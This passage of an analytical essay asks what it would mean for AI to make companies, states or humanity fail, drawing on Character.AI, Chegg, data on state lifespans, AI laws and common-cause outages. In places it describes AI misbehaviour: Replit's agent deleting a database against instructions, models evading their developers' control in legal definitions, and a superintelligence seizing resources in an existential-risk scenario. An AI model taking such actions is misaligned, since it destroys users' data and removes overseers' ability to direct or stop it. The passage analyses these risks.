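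A business that had attracted one unworkable offer thus found a buyer within two months, and the price more than doubled in that time, as one would expect if the lawsuits had been keeping buyers away. However, the price was only about half of a year's revenue at August's rate, whereas a valuation of $1 billion in 2025 would have been 33 times revenue. Bidders evidently put a low value on the business even without its liabilities.

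The bidders were also competing for a company with few staff left. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees, including the chief executive, had gone to Disney, which expected to pay them $180 million over three years. That is nine times what Disney offered for the technology. Officials from 41 states complained that the hiring had disadvantaged other bidders. The departures came too late to explain years of losses, but they left the company little chance of carrying on alone. An earlier loss of staff may have done more damage. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence and hired the founders, and Character.AI then stopped building its own models.

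As of 5 December 2026, the court had scheduled the sale hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete the sales around the end of the month. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that state attorneys general and a privacy watchdog had asked to delay the hearing by a week. The states object to transferring users' conversations, some of which mention self-harm or suicidal thoughts, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). The company says that the sale will exclude the accounts of users under 18 and that the buyer will keep the platform running.

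Character.AI has failed if failure means entering bankruptcy. If it means the end of the service, Character.AI hasn't failed yet, and may not.

The evidence that competitors' AI ended the company is much weaker. BetaKit's argument would explain the fall in users, but so would the ban on teenagers, the advertisements and the usage limits. Revenue also rose while competing models were improving. To support the claim, someone would have to show that users left for those models, for instance by asking people who closed their accounts where they went.

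### Chegg and other companies' AI

Chegg, an American company that sells homework help by subscription, has a stronger case that other companies' AI harmed it. In May 2023 its chief executive said that ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day. In February 2025 Chegg sued Google over the AI summaries at the top of search results. That October it cut 45% of its staff, blaming AI and a fall in visits from Google. By then its shares had lost about 99% of their peak value.

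Unlike Character.AI, Chegg earned far more from each subscriber than it spent on serving them, so losing each one hurt its finances. But the company survived the job cuts, and at the same time its board finished a review of a possible sale and decided to stay independent. If failure means bankruptcy or liquidation, Chegg was shrinking in October 2025, but it was too early to say it had failed.

The 99% fall also overstates the effect of AI, because it is measured from the wrong date. Chegg's shares peaked at more than $110 in February 2021, when students were studying at home during the pandemic. They lost nearly half their value in one day that November, after the company reported weak demand. When OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later, the price was about $30, already nearly three quarters below the peak. The end of the pandemic boom is the obvious explanation for that earlier fall.

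The later fall is harder to explain without AI. The shares fell more than 95% from $30, long after students had gone back to classrooms. Some students might have left Chegg anyway, because of the price or because universities were treating the use of its answers as cheating. But those problems were older than ChatGPT and don't explain why the decline got so much worse after its release.

Chegg's own records could settle more of this. ChatGPT couldn't read images until the autumn of 2023, so if students were leaving for ChatGPT, demand for answers to purely written questions should have fallen before demand for answers to questions with diagrams. If the end of the pandemic was responsible, both should have fallen at the same time. If Google's summaries were stopping students from reaching the site, Chegg would have lost new visitors from search while existing subscribers renewed as before.

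### A test on many companies

Case studies like these can show how AI might end a company, but not whether companies that use it fail more often. To find that out, researchers need to follow a large group of companies and compare those that use AI with those that don't.

Researchers should define failure before they see any results. A reasonable choice is entry into bankruptcy, liquidation or administration within five years, with takeovers recorded separately. Under that definition, Character.AI would count as a failure and a shrunken Chegg would not. If researchers chose the definition afterwards, they could make Chegg a failure or Character.AI a survivor to suit the result they wanted.

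To test whether a company's own AI can end it, the study should look at companies whose AI systems can change live data, make payments or deal with the public without a person's approval. It should compare them with companies of similar size, age, industry and debt that haven't given AI such powers. Grouping companies by whether they use AI at all would be too vague, because an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot exposes a company to very little danger.

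The number of companies needed depends mainly on how many of them fail. In Daepp and colleagues' data, recorded bankruptcies and liquidations came to about 0.46% of listed companies a year. Suppose that the AI systems double this to 0.92%. With two groups of equal size, the number of failures the study needs is

d = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln R)²

where R is the ratio between the two hazard rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that if AI made no difference, the study would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that if AI really does multiply the hazard by R, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. With R = 2, d is about 65.

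The average failure rate across both groups would be 0.69% a year, so the study would need roughly 9,400 company-years to observe 65 failures (65 divided by 0.69%). The expected number of failures would be about 22 among the companies without these AI systems and 43 among those with them. Some companies would merge or leave the stock exchange during the study, so it would have to start with about 2,200 companies to get 9,400 company-years in five years.

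Smaller effects need far larger studies.

| Effect of AI on the failure rate | Failures needed | Company-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Triples it | 26 | 2,800 |
| Doubles it | 65 | 9,400 |
| Raises it by half | 191 | 33,000 |
| Raises it by a fifth | 945 | 190,000 |

Unequal groups also require a larger sample. If only one company in ten had given AI such powers, detecting a doubling of the failure rate would take about 182 failures and 36,000 company-years. Studying small private companies would reduce the sample needed, because more of them fail. British figures imply that 1.1% of active companies fail each year, and at that rate about 4,000 company-years would be enough if the groups were equal.

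All these figures assume that companies fail independently, which they wouldn't if a fault in one widely used model bankrupted many of them at once.

A study that finds no difference can also be informative. Suppose it ends with 65 failures, divided almost evenly between the groups. The 95% confidence interval for R would then run from about 0.6 to 1.6. That would be good evidence that AI doesn't double the failure rate, but AI could still be raising it by half.

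### Who adopts AI, and who is left to count

Companies choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may differ from non-adopters even before they adopt it. Profitable companies can afford to experiment, which would make AI look safer than it is. Companies in trouble may replace staff with AI to save money, which would make it look more dangerous. Comparing companies of similar size and debt removes some of this bias, but it doesn't account for how well they are managed. It also helps to check whether adopters were paying their suppliers late in the years before they adopted AI.

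Random assignment would give better evidence. A software supplier that plans to introduce an AI agent could switch it on for a randomly chosen half of its customers a year before the rest. Most suppliers have too few customers to detect a difference in bankruptcies within that year, but they could detect differences in more common events that lead to bankruptcy, such as long outages or large refunds.

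Researchers can also underestimate the harm AI does if they count companies as AI users before they adopt it. A company that adopts AI in the fourth year of a study must have survived the first three. Suppose that companies adopt AI, on average, halfway through a five-year study, and that it doubles their failure rate from 0.46% to 0.92%. If researchers label these companies AI users from the start, they spread two and a half years of failures over five years and get 0.46%, as if AI had made no difference. They can avoid this error by counting each company as a non-user until the day it adopts AI.

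Hidden use of AI causes a similar error. Employees may connect AI agents to company systems without telling anyone. If this happened at a fifth of the companies counted as non-users, a true doubling of the failure rate would look like an increase of about two thirds, and the study would need 120 failures instead of 65 to detect it.

Public reports of AI accidents can't replace such a study. They leave out how many companies used similar systems without trouble, and they tend to miss small firms that closed. They can also overstate AI's role, since managers of a failed company may find it convenient to blame AI. To avoid both missing small firms and overstating AI's role, researchers could take a random sample of failures from an official insolvency register. Assessors would then identify the causes from each company's filings, using rules written in advance.

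Research on AI adoption has mostly measured productivity, employment and growth, which can be misleading about failure. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. It found that adopting AI reduced productivity and profits in the short run, especially at older businesses, and that early adopters that survived later grew faster. The short-run losses make it plausible that adoption pushes some weak companies into failure, but the growth finding leaves out the companies that failed. Most of the AI in the study was industrial technology from before ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence about agents that can delete a database.

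### Findings that would support or refute each claim

A competitor's AI affects every company in the market, including those that don't use AI, so comparing users of AI with non-users wouldn't work. Researchers would have to compare companies by how easily AI can replace their products. For companies that sell AI at a loss, the natural comparison is with other young software companies that raised similar amounts of money.

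| Claim | Findings that would support it | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own AI ends it | Companies that let AI act on live systems fail more often than similar companies, and the failures follow AI accidents | A study large enough to detect a doubling finds equal failure rates, or the failed users were already in trouble when they adopted |
| A competitor's AI ends it | Failures rise first where AI replaces the product best, and departing customers switch to AI | The decline began before the AI product existed, or customers left for ordinary competitors |
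| It sells AI at a loss | Losses grow with use, and similar companies with higher prices or cheaper models survive | Each customer brings in more than they cost to serve |

Even a clear result for the whole group would leave doubt about individual companies. If AI doubled the failure rate, about half of the failures among its users would have happened anyway, and we couldn't tell from the statistics which half. The odds that the contract-review company's own AI caused its failure would then be roughly even, but the company's records could change those odds considerably. A log showing that an agent had destroyed the customer files a month before the company closed would make AI the likely cause. Evidence that the bank had already refused to renew the company's loan would make AI a less likely cause.

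## What it means for a society to fail, and what the historical record shows

An insolvency register gives the date on which a company failed, but nobody keeps such a register for societies. The word "society" can mean a population, the state that rules it, or the institutions and services that people rely on, and these don't all end together. Someone who says that AI could destroy a society may be thinking of any of four events:

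- the end of a government, when the people in charge lose power and others take over the same offices
- the end of a state, when the offices themselves disappear or a foreign power absorbs them
- the collapse of institutions and services, when courts, tax offices, power stations or food markets stop working for most people
- the destruction of a people, whose members die or can no longer live as a group

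Roman governments ended often and violently, centuries before the Roman state did. *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, a statistical paper, cites a count in which 43 of 69 emperors died by murder, by suicide or in battle. The army and the tax collectors usually went on to serve the next emperor. The state lasted until 476 in the west, when the general Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus, and until 1453 in the east.

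Services did not fail at the same time as the government. In Britain, towns, coinage and mass-produced pottery largely disappeared in the decades after 410, while there was still an emperor in Italy. In the city of Rome, Odoacer kept the Senate and much of the administration, and the aqueducts ran until a besieging army cut them in 537. Most people in Italy and Gaul stayed where they were, and their descendants still speak languages that grew out of Latin. A state that is growing in power can also destroy another people, as Rome did in 146 BC when it destroyed Carthage and sold the survivors into slavery.

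### Tainter and Kemp on collapse

Joseph Tainter, an American anthropologist, wrote the most widely used definition of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). A society collapses when it undergoes a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity" (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*). Complexity includes the number of specialised occupations, the layers of authority and the amount of central coordination. A level is "established" if the society has been at it, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations (quoted at greater length in Synthetic Zero's *Joseph Tainter on ‘Collapse’*, 2021). The loss must happen within a few decades, and Tainter calls anything slower a decline.

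Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), sets a stricter standard for societal failure in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). Kemp uses "Goliath" to mean a hierarchy in which some people dominate others, largely by violence. The book defines societal collapse as the break-up of several systems of power, with losses in hierarchy, population density and the energy a society captures (quoted in Peace Magazine's 2026 review, *Goliath’s Curse*). Kemp has other names for partial failures, which Hinesight's *collapse the comforting and the scary* summarises as state failure, economic collapse and population collapse. Kemp considers a society collapsed only when these happen together, fairly quickly and for a long time.

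The two definitions can classify the same event differently.

| Event | Under Tainter's definition | Under Kemp's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe | No collapse, since kingdoms and the Church kept working | Population collapse |
| Great Depression | No collapse | Economic collapse |
| Somalia after 1991 | Unclear, since the independent state was only 31 years old | State failure |
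| Mycenaean Greece after about 1200 BC | Collapse | Societal collapse |

Neither definition requires people to be worse off afterwards. Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding complexity, and that each addition tends to require more resources and achieve less, until many of their members would be better off with a simpler way of life. The definitions also leave out a society whose services run smoothly under AI systems that nobody can overrule. Its complexity might even increase, so "loss of control" describes that outcome better than "collapse".

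### How long states have lasted

States are easier to count than societies. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states to test whether states become more likely to end as they age. One of their two databases, MOROS ("Mortality of States"), supplied 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). The other, Seshat, is maintained by archaeologists and historians and supplied 291 political units.

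*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes how the first database was compiled. Kemp and a colleague took dates from surveys of empires, an encyclopedia, Seshat and a database of wars, and checked most of them against other literature. They counted something as a state if it had central institutions that took resources from the people of a territory by force and imposed rules on them. They recorded a state as "terminated" when experts broadly agreed that it had ended, and used no numerical threshold. Where experts disagreed, the database gives the earliest and latest credible dates.

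Termination therefore covers very different events. It can mean the loss of government, writing and much of the population, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a warlord founding a new Chinese dynasty and keeping most of the old officials. CSER describes a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. It advises researchers to run their analysis on every version.

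In both databases, the hazard rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then stayed roughly level. The patterns were similar in Europe, China and the early Americas. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* contrasts this with human ageing, in which the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years and never levels off in this way.

An invented example shows what such a hazard does to survival. Suppose that the hazard starts at zero, rises steadily to 1% a year at age 200 and then stays there. At age t it is t/20,000, and the hazards up to that age add up to the area of a triangle, so for the first two centuries

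S(t) = exp(−t²/40,000)

The average state then lasts 186 years, close to the average of about 200 that Resilience reports. The last column of the table gives the survival of states with the same average life but a constant hazard of 0.54% a year.

| Age | Still existing, rising hazard | Still existing, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 94% | 76% |
| 100 years | 78% | 58% |
| 200 years | 37% | 34% |
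| 300 years | 14% | 20% |
| 400 years | 5% | 12% |

The clearest sign of ageing is therefore that fewer states end early than would if their risk of ending were constant. Of 324 states, about 72 would end in their first century if the risk rose with age, compared with about 135 if it were constant.

An earlier study, *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011), concluded that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. Daepp and colleagues found roughly the same for listed companies. Kemp puts Arbesman's sample at 42 empires, none later than AD 600. The newer study has far more cases, and its results agree across two databases, which is a good reason to prefer it.

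However, the way states get into a database could also explain why so few states in it ended early. To qualify for MOROS, a state needed institutions that worked without relying on the ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might fail that test, and historians may have no record of one that lasted ten years. Both problems would make young states look safer than they were. Seshat doesn't fully remove this doubt, because it also depends on which states left enough evidence.

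Kemp also excluded 30 political units because their dates were too uncertain or because they might not have been states. The Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui (Easter Island) were among them, so several of the most famous examples of collapse aren't in the data.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or exploitative institutions might weaken states over time. A rising hazard fits all of these explanations, so lifespans alone can't show which of them matters. Tim Kohler, a co-author, thinks that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether it survives them.

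### Modern states, and the people who lived through the endings

None of the 324 states had an electricity grid or a central bank, and none had signed the United Nations Charter. Scheffer argues that some of the old causes of instability, such as scarcity and a sense of unfairness, still operate. That is plausible, but the study includes no modern states to test it on. States still disappear. Kemp counts 202, of which fifty have disappeared since 1816, thirty-five of them violently.

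Modern regimes may age differently. *Cliophysics*, a 2010 analysis of African countries, found that the failure rate was often U-shaped: high for a new regime, then flat, then rising again. In the premodern data, new states were the safest. These results are compatible because the African study counted changes of regime rather than the ends of states, but they are a reason not to apply the premodern curve to a country today.

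Anyone who applied it anyway would have to decide how old the country is. Estonia declared independence in 1918, lost it to the Soviet Union in 1940 and regained it in 1991. In the invented example, the hazard is about 0.18% a year if the state's age is counted from 1991 (35 years) and 0.54% if it is counted from 1918 (108 years), so choosing the earlier date triples the calculated hazard. Under the strict 25-year rule, the first Estonian state ended in 1940, but the Estonian people survived and had a state again half a century later.

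The data also don't show what an ending was like for the people who lived through it. Kemp thinks it was often an improvement. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, cites skeletons from the Roman world as part of the evidence. By the end of the western empire, people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and in the Mediterranean they began to grow taller again only after Rome's decline. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, a Bangladesh Post reprint of an essay by the researchers behind the 2023 study, cites a calculation that the late western empire was about three quarters of the way to the greatest inequality theoretically possible. A farmer who no longer had to feed the empire's army and landlords may well have eaten better.

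But taller skeletons from a later generation can't show how many people died or fled in between. If war and disease leave fewer people on the same land, the survivors may eat better no matter who governs them.

Kemp's modern example is Somalia, where the government fell in 1991. Speaking from memory, Kemp told Wismayer that over the following decade maternal mortality fell by 30%, overall mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by 20%. Comparing only the start and end of the decade leaves out the famine of 1992, which killed roughly 200,000 people. Somalia was already in a civil war before 1991, so conditions were very bad to begin with. To argue that Somalis were better off without a state, one would have to estimate how they would have fared under a tolerable one, perhaps by looking at neighbouring countries.

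### Legal thresholds far below collapse

Lawmakers who regulate AI have set their thresholds at much smaller harms. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers the developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to either of two harms in a single incident:

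- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that was already publicly available in much the same form.

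An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a higher threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the act now uses the same definition as California.

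The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that use the models. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. If AI-generated lies destroyed trust in an election without hurting anyone or damaging property, the harm could fit the European definition but not the Californian one.

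The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which it describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that this description could already cover a coding agent that deletes a database against instructions, as Replit's did. It proposes three degrees of loss of control instead. A "deviation" does some harm but falls short of a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can eventually contain it, and "strict" loss of control ends in something as severe and permanent as human extinction.

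The boundary between the first two degrees is an economic loss of about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues reached this figure by adjusting a 2011 threshold for inflation. In a risk assessment that year, the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million.

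Stix and colleagues put every survivable disaster above $1.4 billion in their bounded category. The American economy produces that much in less than half an hour, so a bad week for one bank may get the same label as the collapse of a country. At the other end of their scale, they price human extinction at about $550 trillion, nearly 400,000 times the $1.4 billion threshold. Their chart has separate axes for how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, but they use the same economic estimate for both, so it can't distinguish a large loss that ends quickly from a smaller one that goes on for years. For a society, the second may be more dangerous.

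A harm can pass all the numerical thresholds and leave society intact. The hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 took about $6.3 billion. If a frontier model had carried out the same theft without meaningful human oversight, the loss would have been more than six times California's property threshold. Yet Binance began to reopen withdrawals three days later, and no country was in danger. It makes sense to set the thresholds low, because SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and a report that came only after a society had collapsed would be too late to help. But crossing a threshold doesn't show that a model could end a society, and a law that looks at single incidents can miss harms that accumulate.

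### Testing a claim about one country

Take the claim that AI will make Estonia unable to govern or supply itself. Estonia is a good test case because its government provides most of its services online, and about half of the votes in its 2023 parliamentary election came in over the internet. A testable version might read:

> There is a 2% chance that by 31 December 2036 failures or attacks involving AI will have left Estonia unable to supply its people or govern itself for twelve months in a row, and that this would not have happened without AI.

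The 2% is invented, and so are the thresholds below, but someone who makes the claim has to choose some thresholds in advance.

For supply, the simplest measure is the number of people without an essential service multiplied by the number of days they go without it. If we count Estonia as unable to supply itself when, on average over the year, a fifth of its 1.37 million people lack electricity, running water or a way to pay for food, the threshold is about 100 million person-days. In April 2025 a blackout hit nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal for much of a day. A similar blackout in Estonia lasting a full day would add 1.4 million person-days, or 1.4% of the threshold.

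We need two measures of a state's ability to govern. One is tax capacity, since a state that can't collect taxes soon can't pay its police or doctors. The threshold could be twelve months in which inflation-adjusted tax receipts fall below half their average over the previous five years, unless parliament chose to cut taxes that far. A recession also lowers receipts, but rarely by half.

The other is whether anyone holds power with general consent. It is better to ask whether the courts and the main parties recognise the same government a year after the vote than to rely on complaints about the election, which are too common to be a good measure. A country can also go a long time without a new government and still function. Belgium went 541 days without one in 2010 and 2011 because its parties couldn't agree on a coalition, but caretaker ministers went on collecting taxes and paying pensions.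 For this claim, Estonia should therefore count as unable to govern itself only if it passes both thresholds in the same twelve months.

A 2% claim will probably be followed by no failure even if the 2% is right, so it helps to have an indicator that can change earlier. Recovery time is a promising one. If a shock opens up a gap G₀ between normal service and actual service, and the gap then closes at a steady rate k, the gap after t days is

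G(t) = G₀ × exp(−kt)

and nine tenths of it has closed after 2.3/k days. With k at 1 this takes a little over two days, and with k at 0.1 it takes 23. If k keeps falling from one shock to the next, the society is losing its ability to recover, a pattern that researchers on complex systems call critical slowing down.

There is historical evidence for this indicator. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses yearly records of construction and climate from eight centuries in what is now the south-western United States. Four of the five major transformations followed a measurable loss of resilience. The Pueblo societies farmed maize, so the result is only suggestive for a country that depends on software. Analysts would also have to compare shocks of similar size, because a bigger outage takes longer to repair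 even in a healthy system.

| Indicator | Readings that would support the claim | Readings that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Person-days lost rise year after year, mostly through systems that AI runs or attacks | Losses stay flat while AI takes over more of the work |
| Tax capacity | Receipts fall because the tax office can't assess or collect | Receipts hold up, or fall only in step with the economy |
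| Elections | Courts and parties can't agree who won, because they can't tell real evidence from fabricated evidence | Losers complain, but courts settle the matter and the winner takes office |
| Time to recover | Similar outages take longer and longer to repair | Repairs take as long as before, or AI makes them faster |

The readings in the last column would be strong evidence against a gradual failure, but none of them would rule out a sudden one without warning. Anyone who still expected a collapse would need to explain what could cause it so suddenly.

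Comparing Estonia with Latvia and Lithuania can help identify the cause of a failure. The three countries are similar in size, share neighbours and depend on connected power grids. Suppose Estonia had handed much more of its administration to AI than the other two. If services then deteriorated only in Estonia, AI would be a likely explanation. If services failed in all three countries at once, investigators should first look for an act of war or a fault in the grid.

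## Whether failures at one scale add up to failure at the next

A society could cope with losing many companies to AI over twenty years, because others would replace them, but it would be in far more trouble if the same companies all failed in one week. How likely that is depends more on whether companies fail for the same reason than on how often they fail.

Take 100 companies that each have a 1% chance of failing this year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more of them fail is

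P = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to k = 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k companies out of 100. This comes to about 8 in 100 million. Now suppose that half of each company's risk comes from a single event that would ruin all 100. Each company still has a 1% chance of failing, and the average is still one failure a year, but the chance of ten or more failures rises to about 1 in 200.

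| Share of each company's risk that comes from the shared event | Chance that ten or more fail in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 8 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |

Even if the shared event accounts for only a hundredth of the risk, it makes ten failures in a year more than a thousand times as likely. Anyone who says that company failures will add up to the failure of a society is therefore claiming a common cause, meaning a single event or dependency that makes many otherwise separate things fail together.

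A common cause of failure can stay hidden for a long time because it makes years without any failures more likely, even when the average risk is the same. If the risks are independent, none of the 100 companies fails in about 37% of years. If the shared event accounts for half the risk, that rises to about 60%, because the failures it causes are concentrated in rare disasters. By the rule of three, it would take 600 years without the shared event to bring the upper bound on its annual probability down to 0.5%.

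A common cause of company failures threatens a society only if it also takes away the substitutes for what those companies provide. If ten contract-review vendors closed on the same day, lawyers would go back to reading contracts themselves, but if ten large banks closed, people might have no other way to pay for food.

### Shared suppliers, trading habits and software flaws

Suppliers are the best-documented common cause. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices (McManus, 2024, *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI*). In late 2025 a file at the web security firm Cloudflare unexpectedly doubled in size and spread through its network, cutting off services from ChatGPT to a New Jersey transit app. Experts cited in The Week's *Blackouts* say outages aren't becoming more common, but each one reaches further because Amazon,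 Google and Microsoft now have about 60% of the cloud-computing market. The Financial Stability Board's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* reports that a Google Cloud failure in London interrupted card payments and cash withdrawals at the financial app Revolut, along with services at several other financial institutions.

AI may deepen this dependence. Some technology companies now sell both AI models and the computing infrastructure that the models need. A bank that buys two models in case one fails may therefore find that both run on the same cloud.

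These cases are good evidence that many companies can stop operating at the same time, but not that they can all go bankrupt at the same time. The contract-review company from the earlier example could last four months without income, so an outage of a few hours would barely hurt it. To bankrupt many companies, a fault in a shared model would have to last for months or cause irreversible damage, for example by sending out their money or deleting every copy of their records.

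Firms that trade alike could do that kind of damage quickly. When Knight Capital's trading software went wrong in 2012, much of its loss was a gain for the traders on the other side. But if many firms relied on similar AI models, they might all try to sell the same assets at once and find few buyers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that future AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and so amplify a shock.

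A flaw in widely used software could be another common cause of failure, because an attacker who finds it can use it against thousands of organisations before they repair it. Investors who have all bet on AI can also lose money together if AI earns less than they expected, even if no AI system malfunctions. The Financial Stability Board (2026) is concerned that borrowed money, high share prices and optimism about AI could together make a market fall worse.

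### What the financial authorities know

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In early 2025 it asked its members how they monitored AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation.

Most of the authorities collected data on the use of AI, but they defined AI differently, and only a few collected data on whether it makes markets move together. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) described monitoring as still at an early stage and found that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously, with apparently little use in critical functions so far. The authorities therefore didn't know which row of the table above applied.

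Their warnings became sharper in 2026. In April, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the bank was running simulations and studying how AI agents might affect trading. By July, the bank saw a "significant increase" in the risks from cyber and operational weaknesses, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. In August, Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, told financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in The Record).

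These are informed judgements about what AI models can now do to software. They are a good reason to prepare, but nobody has yet measured how much of the financial system's risk comes from shared AI.

### Seven outages in seven days

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, seven large organisations had serious technical failures. The causes below come from KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* and TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026).

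| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Network malfunction involving overloaded old equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | System outage, with no further explanation |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
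| 17 November | Marriott | Unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance and security patches |

The aviation failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. Rohit Krishnan, an AI researcher, calculated that this was probably the worst run of technology outages since August 2013. That ranking is weak evidence of a common cause, because one of the nearly 700 weeks since then had to be the worst even if outages happen at random. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack was responsible.

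AI was indirectly connected to at least one case. In October AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some of the NSA's systems did "not come back up" after this patching. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Cobalt told TechRadar that a few months earlier, security teams would have tested updates for longer and rolled them out gradually. They no longer have time, because attackers use the same AI tools to look for flaws.

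Senator Mark Warner saw good reason to believe that the disruptions in general were unintended consequences of making systems safer. The published causes support this for the NSA but not for the aviation authority, where the cause given was old equipment. They don't settle it for Microsoft, which ruled out AI agents but didn't explain what its network fix was for.

Hurried patching is also a weaker common cause than a shared supplier, because it raises the chance of an outage at many organisations without making all of them stop. If it raised that chance from 1% to 5% at each of 100 organisations, ten or more would have an outage about 3% of the time. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether organisations that installed the PHP repairs fastest had more outages than those that waited. They would also need to count break-ins at those that waited, because the unrepaired flaws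 are another common cause of failure.

The damage was far too small to count as a society failing. Even if every American had lost an essential service for a full day, the loss would have been 1.4% of the threshold suggested for Estonia, scaled to the American population.

### From one society to all of them

Humanity would lose its future in this way only if societies failed together and then never recovered. Suppose ten regions of the world collapse at once, and each has an even chance of recovering within any given century. If they recover independently, the chance that none has recovered is about 1 in 1,000 after 100 years and about 1 in a million after 200 years. A permanent collapse therefore needs a second common cause, one that prevents recovery everywhere.

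*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe. The "decisive" hypothesis is that the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources for a goal of its own. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust, until a shock that the world could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

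Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of growing distrust prevent governments from working together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

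The scenario depends on how strongly one disruption leads to others. Suppose that each sets off R more on average. While R is below 1, a single disruption leads to a total of

1 / (1 − R)

disruptions, counting itself. That is 2 if R is 0.5, and 10 if R is 0.9. Once R reaches 1, the chain can go on growing until something else stops it. A society could thus become steadily more fragile for years with little to show for it, and then change very quickly.

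Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a regional crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This answers the point about scale well, since no earlier collapse could have reached every continent within weeks, but it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. Societies recovered from COVID-19, and the connections that spread the virus also helped distribute the vaccines.

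### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which nothing needs to collapse. It starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't work without people. If AI can do the work instead, the systems no longer need people, and people's ability to steer them weakens.

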